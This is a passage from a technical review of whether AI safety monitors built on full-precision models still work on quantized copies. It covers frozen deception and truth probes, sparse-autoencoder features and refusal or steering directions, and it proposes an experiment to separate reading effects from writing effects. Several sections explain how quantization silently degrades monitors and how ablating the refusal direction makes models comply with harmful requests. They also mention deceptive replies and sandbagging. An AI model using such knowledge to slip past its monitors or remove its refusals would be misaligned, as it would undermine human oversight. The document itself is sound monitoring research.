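To find out what the models represented internally, the researchers trained a logistic-regression probe at every layer on the residual stream at the last token before the answer. They trained the probes on statements about five topics, tested them on a sixth, and averaged the accuracy over all six choices of test topic. Accuracy rose steeply between the early and middle layers and levelled off near 100%. The curves were almost the same for 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-bit AWQ copy, and for prompts that demanded honesty and prompts that demanded lies.

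Fu and colleagues don't describe transferring a probe from one model to another, so they apparently trained a separate probe on each model's activations. If so, the result shows that information about truth survives 4-bit quantization, but not that a probe trained on the original model would still work on the quantized one. They also measured the gap between true and false statements relative to the spread within each group. This gap was largest in the original models, so quantization blurred the distinction somewhat. The probing results they describe name only the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so the 2-bit evidence comes from the models' answers.

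The probes detect whether a statement in the prompt is true, and they score it the same way whether or not the model then answers honestly. They therefore can't detect deception on their own, and an operator would have to compare the probe's score with the model's answer to catch a lie.

Other studies of 4-bit models also leave frozen probes untested. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.998 for detecting made-up answers, using probes trained on NF4 models. *DECK* (2026) fitted one probe on NF4 activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another on 16-bit activations, and got matching results. The last-layer activations in the two formats had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. For vectors of equal length, that is a difference of about 20% of their length, which could affect a frozen probe.

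### Monitors built on sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, ideally matches one recognisable concept. A developer can use a feature as a monitor, for example by raising an alarm when a feature for weapons is strongly active. The autoencoder computes a feature's strength much as a linear probe computes its score, except that it sets weak values to zero.

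In the second of the two Duan studies, the autoencoders were frozen, as the probes were in the first. Duan took public autoencoders trained on the full-precision versions of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, ran the same text through the original and rounded models, and calculated how closely each feature's strength in one correlated with its strength in the other. A feature survived if the correlation was above 0.9 and counted as damaged if it was below 0.5. The results for Gemma include the change in perplexity:

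| Bits | Change in perplexity (Gemma) | Survived (Gemma) | Damaged (Gemma) | Survived (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% | 98.3% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% | 86.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% | 62.4% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | 14.5% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved while almost a fifth of the features fell below the survival line. Duan concludes that perplexity can miss damage to a model's features. *RDQ* reports a correlation of 0.999 between total drift and the logarithm of perplexity across six methods. Both findings can be true, because *RDQ* compares 16-, 4- and 3-bit models, where perplexity varies widely, while Duan's mismatch occurs at 6 and 7 bits, where perplexity changes by only a few per cent.

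The unquantized Gemma had a perplexity of 459 on the short passages in the main test and 46 on longer ones, both high for a model of this kind. Small improvements in perplexity after rounding could therefore result from the test setup, and the features may behave differently on text that the model predicts better.

Only 12% of features survive at 4 bits, yet frozen probes on a closely related model, Gemma-2-2B-it, kept nearly all their AUROC. This is partly because Duan used plain rounding with one scale for each output channel, which is much coarser than the block-by-block NF4 in the probe benchmark. The survival criterion is also stricter. Suppose a monitor's harmful and benign scores follow bell curves two standard deviations apart, and rounding adds independent noise until the old and new scores correlate at 0.9 within each class. The AUROC falls only from 0.921 to 0.898, which would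 not count as a big drop in the probe benchmark. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 0.760, so a monitor that relied on one of the damaged features would be much worse at separating harmful from benign inputs. The criterion is lenient in one respect, because adding a constant to every value leaves the correlation at 1. A feature can therefore "survive" and still give the wrong alarm rate.

Developers may be able to choose features that withstand rounding. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter for peak strength survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Pruning to a similar perplexity damaged largely the same features as quantization, so evidence from pruned models is somewhat more relevant to quantized ones than it appeared from the vision-model comparison in the previous section.

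A study on the forum LessWrong, *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, is more optimistic. It used frozen autoencoders on Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, in LLM.int8() and NF4. The share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct barely changed:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|
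| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.42% | 0.41% | 0.44% |

Quantization had moved the activations by 1.1 to 1.9 times the autoencoder's normal error, so the test was fine enough to detect a change. However, the autoencoder was reconstructing the quantized model's own activations, which it could do well even if different features were now active on the same text. That would be a failure for a monitor that watches one feature. The study is good evidence that an old autoencoder can still reconstruct a quantized model's activations, but it does not test whether a monitor built on a single feature still works.

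### Models released in low precision

Some developers release models with low-precision weights from the start. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 largely in an 8-bit format and released it with 8-bit weights in December 2024. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 weights shares one scale.

Such a model may have no higher-precision version to train a monitor on, in which case there is no mismatch. Converting the weights to 16 bits for research doesn't create a mismatch, because the converted weights keep essentially the same rounded values. Rounding the weights again, for example from 8 bits to 4, would create one.

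Quantization-aware training is riskier for a frozen probe. A developer trains the model further while simulating the rounding, so that it learns to compensate. Google DeepMind offers Gemma 4 checkpoints made this way, and PV tuning has a similar purpose. The resulting model may answer better than one that was simply rounded, but both training and rounding have changed its activations. Training was what broke frozen probes in Duan's benchmark, although teaching a model to tolerate rounding might disturb them less than teaching it new behaviour. Nobody appears to have published a test of a 16-bit safety probe on a model's quantization-aware version.

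### Which monitors researchers have tested at each bit width

The table covers monitors on models with quantized weights. "None found" means there is no known published test at that bit width, so a monitor may or may not work there.

| Monitor | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe, ranking | AUROC almost unchanged (Duan) | Almost unchanged in most tests; average loss of 3.6 points in one 3B model (Bakker and Louizos) | None found | None found |
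| Frozen linear probe, alarm rate at a strict threshold | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Probe or readout refitted at each precision | AUROC within 0.011 (Prosvirnin and colleagues) | Information still readable (Fu and colleagues; *DECK*) | None found | None found |
| Frozen sparse autoencoder, single features | 98–99% survive (Duan) | 12–15% survive plain rounding (Duan) | None found | None found |
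| Frozen sparse autoencoder, reconstruction | Almost unchanged (Gemma 3) | Almost unchanged under NF4 (Gemma 3) | None found | None found |

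## Monitors that read text the quantized model writes

Most tests of frozen probes give the original and quantized models the same text. Duan and Bakker and Louizos, for example, score prompts, which are the same for both models. A deception monitor usually scores the reply, because a lie appears only once the model answers, and a quantized model often writes a different reply. The monitor's alarms can therefore change even if quantization has no effect on how the model processes a given text.

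### Reading and writing

Let s(M, t) be a probe's score when model M processes text t. Suppose that the full-precision model F answers a prompt with reply x, and the quantized model Q answers the same prompt with reply y. The total change in the score is

s(Q, y) − s(F, x) = [s(Q, x) − s(F, x)] + [s(Q, y) − s(Q, x)]

The left-hand bracket is the reading effect. Both models process the same reply, so their scores differ only because of drift. For a linear probe, this difference is the w · d of earlier sections. The right-hand bracket is the writing effect, the difference caused by the new words.

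A small rounding error usually has little effect when a model reads a fixed text, but it can have a large effect when the model writes its own, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, the error can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

### When rounding changes the words

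*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, by Alizishaan Khatri, measured how much number format and batch size change a probe's verdicts. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B in a 32-bit format and two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. BF16 covers a wider range of values than FP16 but rounds about eight times as coarsely. Khatri also varied the batch size, the number of inputs a processor handles at once, between 4, 8 and 16. Batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and because each addition rounds slightly, the order can affect the result.

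The 768 probes, some linear and some small neural networks, classified film-review sentences as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Each probe read a single token, which was the last prompt token or the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token. Khatri trained every probe at one format and batch size, froze it, and applied it to the others. The models always chose the highest-scoring next token, so random sampling could not cause any differences. Khatri had to leave Gemma out in FP16 because its activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold.

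The table shows how often a probe classified the same example differently in two runs. Tokens count as matching if they were the same at every position Khatri recorded.

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all cases | Tokens matched | Tokens diverged | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
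| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. During generation, the rate stayed between 0.12% and 0.15% where the tokens matched but reached 12.9% where they had diverged. The roughly one-fifth of cases that diverged accounted for about 96% of the changed verdicts at the 20th token.

The new text is a more likely cause of the changed verdicts than the chance that cases with diverging text are harder for the probe to classify. Harder cases should also have had unstable verdicts at the prompt, where the text was identical in both runs, but the verdicts for these cases changed only 0.11% of the time there.

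In BF16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases and the 20th in 25%. It altered the 20th token in 3.6% of cases in FP16 and in none at 32 bits. When the text diverged, for whatever reason, between 12.5% and 15.8% of the monitor's verdicts at the 20th token changed. The numerical settings therefore affected the verdicts mainly through how often they changed the text.

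In this experiment, new text changed which examples the probe flagged but hardly changed how many. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts switched in one direction and 6,813 in the other. AUROC changed by at most 0.05 percentage points, and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate changed by at most 0.34 percentage points.

Khatri did not quantize any weights, and sentiment and spam are not safety tasks, so the study shows the mechanism but not how large the effect is for safety monitors on quantized models. Also, a film review's sentiment does not depend on what the model writes after it, so when two verdicts on the same review disagree, one must be wrong. Whether a reply is deceptive depends on the reply itself, so a deception probe that changes its verdict when the reply changes may be right both times.

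### How much quantization changes a reply

Longer replies diverge more often. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on maths and coding problems. Across six models, between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed. In one model's maths answers, half of the divergences they traced began where the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16.

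Quantization can change a model's wording without changing the content. On a set of coding problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical text in the two formats only 26.2% of the time, but both programs passed or both failed 97.6% of the time. On maths problems, however, Du and colleagues found that 19% of the same model's final answers switched between right and wrong.

Quantized weights have a similar effect. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, replayed Qwen3-8B's replies through a copy quantized to an average of 5.7 bits per weight. The copy's preferred next token differed from the one the original had written at 1.9% of 6,531 positions, mostly because of synonyms and punctuation. If such disagreements were independent, half of all replies would diverge within 36 tokens.

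At 4 bits the gap is wider. Helcig and colleagues measured the overlap between the original and quantized models' next-token probabilities, which is the highest rate at which tokens sampled from the two could match. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was 95.2% with 4-bit QTIP, a quantization method, and 91.7% with the 3-bit version. Assuming independence again, half of the 4-bit replies would diverge from the original model's within about 14 tokens. These lengths are rough because disagreements tend to cluster where a model is unsure. Still, a 4-bit model will rarely reproduce a long reply word for word.

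Many deployed models choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so even the full-precision model words its reply differently each time. A developer who calibrates a monitor on many such replies has already allowed for this variation. The greater risk is that quantization changes the replies in a consistent way, for example by making them longer or more hesitant.

Some evidence of such changes comes from models that reason at length before they answer. Helcig and colleagues found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B wrote 2.9% more reasoning tokens on maths problems than the original, while their 5.7-bit copy wrote no more than the original. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared how a BF16 model and a 3-bit AWQ copy continued the same text. The two models' predictions differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". The 3-bit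 model also wrote more of these words relative to mathematical content.

A monitor that averages over tokens would register this change. If a share p of the tokens are hesitation words with a mean score of a, and the rest have a mean score of b, the average is

p·a + (1 − p)·b

If hesitation words scored one unit higher than other words and their share rose from 10% to 15%, the average score would rise by 0.05. If the averages for honest replies had a standard deviation of 0.2, this would be a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.9%. False positives would increase even if the probe scored every word as before.

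Quantization can also change the property that a monitor is meant to detect. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized versions of ten models for social bias. On some datasets, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even though the overall bias score did not change significantly. Models with 4-bit weights changed 4 to 6 times as many responses as those with 8-bit weights, and responses the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as those it was confident about. A safety classifier judged the free-form replies, but Hua and colleagues found it imprecise on two of the four free-form datasets, so some switches may be labelling errors.

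### How deception probes score a reply

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which trained logistic regression on activations from layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probe scores every token of the reply, and the reply's score is the average. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced this probe with the same model and layer.

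For a reply of n tokens with activation vectors h₁ to hₙ, the score is

(1/n) × [(w · h₁ + b) + … + (w · hₙ + b)] = w · h̄ + b

where h̄ is the average activation vector. Averaging reduces independent rounding errors by a factor of √n, so on a fixed reply the score should be steadier than one taken from a single token. Any drift that recurs from token to token remains. Averaging may also soften the writing effect, since two differently worded replies can have similar averages, and Khatri's single-token probes had no such protection. But a longer reply also has more chances to diverge.

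Later work on how well deception probes transfer between datasets suggests which kinds of new text could make them less accurate. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on replies from roleplaying scenarios, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged over the reply. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Probes trained directly on those datasets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, using only the 100 directions along which the roleplaying activations varied most. The information was therefore present in those directions, but the roleplaying probe had given too much weight to features specific to its training data, which Yoo and Skapars describe as surface features. A change of style could change such a probe's scores even if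 the model lies no more than before.

Length may be one such feature. *Rift* (2026) describes a deception probe that transfers between model families. Its deceptive prompts were longer than its honest ones, and the transfer became less reliable when neutral filler made their lengths equal. The probe had probably learned length as well as deception. If a quantized model writes longer replies, the added length alone could shift the probe's scores.

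A lie detector's accuracy also depends on which model wrote its training replies. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained detectors on replies written by other models, then applied them to replies written by the model under test. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector set to catch nearly all lies also flagged more than half of the truthful replies. Detectors trained on the model's own replies did better. A 4-bit copy writes much more like its 16-bit original than a different model does, so the problem should be smaller after quantization. Nobody appears to have measured how much smaller.

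### The closest existing tests

No known published study has trained a deception probe on a full-precision model and applied it unchanged to a quantized one. In the closest study, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran their training procedure with 4-bit and BF16 versions of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The lie detector's AUROC and false-positive rate were about the same at both precisions.

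This is encouraging because the comparison included thresholds that caught as many as 99% of lies. However, they apparently trained a separate detector and set a new threshold at each precision. The replies also came from a fixed dataset, so both versions read the same text. The result shows that lies remain detectable in 4-bit activations, much as Fu and colleagues found for true and false statements, but the experiment does not test a frozen probe or the effect of having the quantized model write the text.

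The welfare experiment on Qwen3-4B used frozen probes, including one for distress in the model's replies. But every version of the model processed the same conversations, so this experiment too measures only how quantization changes the activations on fixed text. Duan's response-side probes lost more AUROC than the prompt-side probes (0.082 against 0.030), but those losses followed fine-tuning rather than quantization.

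### Separating the two effects

To separate reading from writing, a researcher could train a deception probe on a 16-bit model's own replies, set its threshold, freeze both, and apply them to every combination of writer and reader:

| Reply written by | Read by the 16-bit model | Read by the 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | Baseline | Reading effect only |
| 4-bit model | Writing effect only | Both effects, as in deployment |

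The top row needs one set of fixed replies, which the researcher feeds through both models token by token, without letting either write anything new. Because the text is identical, the original labels still apply, and any change in score comes from how the quantized model processes the text. Comparing the two scores for each reply also makes small shifts detectable in a modest sample. The researcher should count how many individual verdicts change, because Khatri found that accuracy understated such changes by a factor of two to nine.

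For the bottom row, the 4-bit model writes its own replies to the same prompts, and both models then read them. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a similar setup when they score fine-tuned models' replies with the original model's activations.

The new replies need new labels, preferably from judges who don't know which model wrote them. Suppose the 16-bit model answers 800 prompts honestly and the 4-bit model lies on 50 of them. A perfect probe would flag exactly those 50 replies. Under the old labels, all 50 would count as false alarms, a false-positive rate of 6.25%. The risk is realistic, since the INT4 copy of Qwen3-4B that Agnihotri and colleagues tested fulfilled more requests to deceive someone than the original did.

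Researchers may be able to estimate the false-positive rate without the work of labelling thousands of replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of replies to ordinary chat prompts. Such replies are rarely deceptive, so a researcher could generate 10,000 from each model and check by hand only those that the probe flags. A smaller, fully labelled set of deceptive scenarios would give the true-positive rate.

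The experiment also needs a control in which the 16-bit model answers every prompt twice, with a different random seed or batch size the second time. The difference in scores between the two sets of replies shows how much scores vary without quantization.

The result would also indicate which repair could work. If the 4-bit model misreads the original replies, mapping its activations back towards the 16-bit model's might help. If honest replies from the 4-bit model cause extra false alarms even when the 16-bit model reads them, activation drift isn't the cause of those alarms, and the developer would have to reset the threshold or retrain the probe on text that the quantized model wrote.

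## Whether steering vectors and refusal directions carry over

A linear probe measures how far activations lie along a direction, and a steering vector pushes them along one to change what the model does. Extracting a steering vector from a 16-bit model and using it in a quantized copy creates the same mismatch as reusing a frozen probe. In the most direct test so far, vectors extracted from unquantized models to reduce toxic language worked about as well in 4-bit copies as vectors extracted from the 4-bit copies. No known study gives comparable figures for refusal.

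### How to extract and use a direction

The standard method is the difference of means. A developer runs two contrasting sets of prompts through the model, such as harmful and harmless requests, and records the activations at one layer and token position. The vector is

r = mean harmful activation − mean harmless activation

With three activation values instead of thousands, means of (0.9, −0.2, 1.1) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.7) give r = (0.6, −0.3, 0.4). To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of r to the activations while the model generates text:

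h′ = h + αr

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, a harmless prompt at (0.2, 0.3, 0.6) moves to (0.8, 0, 1.0), close to the harmful average. The developer can also remove the direction:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In many chat models, adding this r makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones, so researchers call it the refusal direction.

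Quantization raises three separate questions about such a vector:

- Similarity: if a researcher extracts r from both versions of the model, do the two vectors point the same way?
- Re-extraction: does a vector extracted from the quantized model steer that model?
- Transfer: does the vector from the full-precision model steer the quantized one?

Applying a steering vector or refusal direction from the original model to the quantized one is the closest comparison to using a frozen probe, because both reuse a direction found before quantization. But steering uses no threshold, so even a successful transfer doesn't show that a monitor's alarm rate will stay the same.

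### How far the direction turns

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* compared the refusal directions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after compression. For LLM.int8() and AWQ, the cosine similarity was between 0.99 and 0.996, an angle of 5 to 8 degrees. According to an appendix, the paper used AWQ at 8 bits rather than the usual 4, so neither result is evidence about 4-bit models.

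In pruned models the cosine ranged from 0.902 down to 0.337, or 26 to 70 degrees. Part of this gap comes from how Chhabra and Khalili chose the vectors. They computed a candidate at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the one whose removal suppressed refusals most, within limits on side effects. In the quantized models, the chosen vector came from the same layer and position as in the original. In four of the five pruned models it came from a different layer or position, so the cosine compares vectors from different places in the network. The fifth had the same layer and position as the original, and its cosine was the highest, at 0.902.

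Three other studies include 4-bit models. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) extracted vectors for sentiment and reasoning length from four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) extracted a toxicity vector from two models with about 2 billion parameters each, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) extracted the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and simulated weight-only quantization.

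| Direction | Compression | Cosine with the original | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (Chhabra and Khalili) | LLM.int8() and 8-bit AWQ | 0.990–0.996 | 5–8° |
| Refusal (Chhabra and Khalili) | Pruning half the weights | 0.337–0.902 | 26–70° |
| Sentiment and length (Bhandari and Wade) | INT8 | 0.989–0.998 | 4–9° |
| Sentiment and length (Bhandari and Wade) | NF4 | 0.945–0.990 | 8–19° |
| Toxicity (Makarov) | INT8 | at least 0.9998 | about 1° or less |
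| Toxicity (Makarov) | NF4 | 0.993–0.996 | 5–7° |
| Refusal (Varshney) | INT8 | 0.9999 | 1° |
| Refusal (Varshney) | INT4 | 0.965 | 15° |

How far the vectors turn depends on the model as well as the bit width. In Bhandari and Wade's NF4 copies, the vectors turned by 16 to 19 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 8 or 9 degrees in Gemma-2-9B.

If the quantized model's own direction is the right one and the full-precision vector lies at an angle θ to it, a steering push of length 1 contributes cos θ along the right direction and sin θ perpendicular to it. These are 0.99 and 0.14 at 8 degrees, and 0.95 and 0.33 at 19 degrees. Even the largest 4-bit rotation in the table would weaken the intended push by only about 5%. The perpendicular part is more of a concern, because it is about a third as long as the intended push and could have unrelated effects.

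Removing a direction also works fairly well when the direction has rotated. If the developer removes the full-precision direction from the quantized model, 1 − cos²θ of the component along the quantized model's own direction remains, where θ is the angle between the two directions. This is 2% at 8 degrees and 11% at 19 degrees.

### What counts as a high cosine

Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05, so every value in the table is far above chance. But chance is too easy a comparison. An average over a limited number of prompts contains sampling noise, so two extractions from the same unchanged model also disagree if they use different prompts. The expected cosine between two such extractions is the noise floor, for which Varshney gives the formula

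expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts per class, which the researcher splits into two halves, one for each extraction. d is the number of activation values, and ρ is the distance between the two class means, in units of the typical spread of one activation value within a class. The term 4/κ is the expected squared length of the noise in each extraction divided by the squared length of the true difference between the means. More prompts or better separated classes make this term smaller, which raises the floor.

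In Qwen2.5-1.5B, d is 1,536, and ρ reached 61.3 at layer 16. With 256 prompts per class, κ is 627 and the expected cosine is 0.994. Across the six layers Varshney tested, the measured floor ranged from 0.979 to 0.994. Two directions extracted from the same unchanged model, each with 128 prompts per class, would therefore typically differ by 6 to 12 degrees, which is about as large as many of the angles in the table.

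Varshney argues that interpreting a cosine requires knowing how many prompts went into it. The main example is the 0.996 that Chhabra and Khalili report for Llama-2-7B. Their description of the experiment gives the sample size as 128 training prompts per class, although Varshney describes it as unreported. The remaining unknown is ρ, which nobody has measured in Llama-2-7B. Two independent extractions of that size would have a cosine of about 0.983 if ρ is the same as in Qwen2.5-1.5B, or about 0.994 if the separation per activation value is the same instead.

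The published cosine of 0.996 is above both floors, so 8-bit quantization probably turned the refusal direction of Llama-2-7B less than a new set of prompts would have. The lowest cosine that Chhabra and Khalili found in a quantized model was 0.99, for Llama-3-8B under LLM.int8(). This result is less clear. Llama-3-8B also has 4,096 activation values, so the same floors apply, and 0.99 lies between them.

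The floor is useful for judging whether a rotation is large enough to matter, but it can miss small rotations. Researchers normally extract both vectors from the same prompts, so most of the sampling noise affects both in the same way, and the cosine between them should be higher than the floor if there is no rotation. A cosine below the floor is therefore strong evidence of rotation, but a small rotation could lower the cosine and still leave it above the floor.

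Varshney applied this test to the refusal direction of Qwen2.5-1.5B with 89 prompts per class. Quantization might simply make the estimate noisier, so Varshney measured the noise floor inside each quantized model by randomly splitting the prompts in half 200 times and comparing the directions from the two halves. In the INT4 model, the cosine between halves averaged 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The cosine between the INT4 and 16-bit directions was 0.965, three standard deviations lower, so the direction had turned by more than sampling noise can explain. At 8 bits, the cosine with the 16-bit direction was 0.9999, well above the floor of 0.983. Varshney calls this "no detected movement" rather than preservation, but a rotation of 1 degree would hardly matter for steering.

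Makarov made a similar comparison for the toxicity vectors, refitting them at full precision on random samples of 80% of the data to measure the noise. NF4 moved the vectors by 11–13% of their length, 2 to 4 times as far as refitting did. Nearly all of the NF4 shift was a change in direction, since the vectors rotated by 5 to 7 degrees, which accounts for a shift of 9–12% of their length.

However, an 80% sample shares most of its data with the full set, so it understates how much entirely new data would change the vector. If an average over N examples has variance v/N, the average over an 80% sample differs from it with variance (1/0.8 − 1)v/N, or 0.25v/N. The averages of two independent sets of N examples differ with variance 2v/N, which is eight times as large, so new data would move the vector √8, or about 2.8, times as far. Quantizing to 4-bit NF4 therefore shifted Makarov's vectors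 0.7 to 1.5 times as far as collecting a new set of comments would.

Bhandari and Wade measured vector rotations of up to 19 degrees at 4-bit precision, but it is unclear whether these exceed sampling noise because the paper doesn't report how much the vectors vary between draws of example pairs. They drew fresh pairs five times for each model and released the vectors, so anyone can calculate this variation from the cosines between the 16-bit vectors from different draws.

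### What a cosine can't detect

Even a cosine of 1 doesn't show that a monitor is safe to reuse. If the average drift is D₁ on harmful prompts and D₀ on harmless ones, the quantized model's vector is

r′ = r + D₁ − D₀

When every prompt drifts by the same amount, D₁ and D₀ cancel, so the cosine misses a common shift just as AUROC does.

Varshney illustrates this with artificial data. Moving all activations along the probe's direction left its AUROC at 0.804 but cut its accuracy at the fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. Weakening the signal along the same direction instead lowered AUROC to as little as 0.670, and a new threshold recovered only 17–37% of the lost accuracy.

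Activations in real 4-bit models also shift along the refusal direction, as described earlier for Qwen2.5-3B. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* shows that this shift depends on the specific rounding errors. The study added the 4-bit copy's rounding errors to the 16-bit weights at several scales. When the reply had a compliant opening, the average position along the full-precision refusal direction changed by −0.36 with half the error, −0.80 with the full error and −2.16 with twice the error. Reversing the sign of the error changed the average by +0.13.

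Position along the refusal direction still predicted behaviour poorly. Across 15 altered copies of Qwen2.5-3B, its rank correlation with the change in compliance was −0.44, which could be chance (p = 0.10). Across 14 copies of Llama-3.2-3B it was −0.54 (p = 0.047), but the copy whose behaviour changed most had shifted the opposite way from the prediction. In Kadadekar's quantized copies, the angle of the refusal direction predicted behaviour no better.

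### Vectors extracted from the quantized model

A developer can avoid the mismatch by extracting a new vector from the quantized model. Chhabra and Khalili did this for their 8-bit copies. Removing the new refusal direction made the models comply with many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They chose and tested each vector on the same 32 validation prompts per class, so the test probably overstates how well the vectors work. But it shows that a single direction still controls much of the refusal behaviour at 8 bits.

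Bhandari and Wade asked whether quantization makes steering more costly. Steering tends to make a model worse at other tasks, and the same α may have a stronger effect on one copy than on another. They therefore compared copies at matched effect. They chose a target level of sentiment from the 16-bit model, usually half of the largest change that steering could produce, and found the strength α* at which each copy reached it. The cost of steering is then

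cost = accuracy without steering − accuracy at α*

where accuracy is the share of 200 GSM8K maths problems that the model solves. The table shows how much higher the cost was in each quantized copy than in the 16-bit model, in percentage points with 90% intervals. The last column gives the accuracy without steering, from separate runs on the length of reasoning.

| Model | INT8 | NF4 | Accuracy without steering (16-bit, INT8, NF4) |
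|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to 1.6) | 1.4 (−1.6 to 4.3) | 91.1%, 90.6%, 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 (−3.9 to 6.3) | 1.2 (−5.5 to 7.9) | 86.3%, 87.4%, 84.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | −2.4 (−7.0 to 2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) | 54.5%, 48.0%, 36.5% |
| All three | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to 3.3) | |

Bhandari and Wade decided in advance to call two costs equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lay within 3 points of zero. The combined INT8 result meets this criterion, but the NF4 result does not. Both results are provisional because they cover three of the 12 combinations of model and behaviour in the final plan.

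Steering appears to reduce maths accuracy less in the NF4 copy of Mistral than in the original, partly because quantization alone had already cut accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, leaving less for steering to damage. Random error probably contributed too. Steering lowered the 16-bit models' accuracy by only 2 to 5 points, so a drop 8 points smaller would mean that steering made the NF4 copy slightly better at maths.

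Quantized models needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the 16-bit steering strength for the same effect, with no consistent increase or decrease. A developer who kept the 16-bit strength would therefore usually get roughly the intended effect.

Reasoning length was harder to control at any precision. Steering could lengthen reasoning gradually until the model ran on to the token limit, but could shorten it by only 12–30% before the model began to return empty answers. Mistral was reliable only for α between −4 and 4 and failed at the next values tested. Quantization did not move these failure points much. In Llama, however, steering for length lowered accuracy by about 2 points at 16 bits and 23 points at INT8. The INT8 drop varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points, that the difference may not be real.

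In all of these results, each steering vector was applied to the same copy of the model it came from. Bhandari and Wade left for later work the question of whether vectors from the full-precision model carry over to quantized copies, and they dropped refusal as a target before collecting the data.

### Full-precision vectors in quantized models

Makarov tested directly whether steering vectors carry over. The vectors came from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic online comments, and steering pushed activations at one middle layer from the toxic average towards the non-toxic one. The models then continued 3,000 prompts likely to draw out toxic text, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. Without steering, the average score at 16 bits was 0.167 for Gemma and 0.213 for Granite. Steering with the difference-of-means vector at strength 3 cut these to 0.025 and 0.050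 but made the text less fluent.

Makarov also tested more complex methods that sort activations into clusters and push each token based on its nearest clusters. At full precision and strength 3, a 32-cluster version left 39% less toxicity than the single vector did in Gemma and 61% less in Granite.

For the NF4 models, Makarov compared methods fitted at full precision with the same methods refitted on the quantized model. He tested the single vector, the 32-cluster version and a simpler 4-cluster version at three strengths on both models. Transferring the full-precision fit did not significantly change toxicity in any of the 18 comparisons. Makarov did not formally test for equivalence, but the 95% intervals limit any extra toxicity from transfer to 14% of the toxicity that remains after steering with the single vector. In Granite at strength 3, the extra toxicity is at most 0.007 on the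 classifier's scale, compared with an unsteered score of 0.213.

Compared with the unsteered model at the same precision, the 32-cluster version reduced toxicity by 88–92%, whether Makarov transferred or refitted it. A fourth method pushed all tokens almost equally, but its vector changed noticeably each time Makarov fitted it. In four of six comparisons, refitting this method left significantly more toxicity than transferring it.

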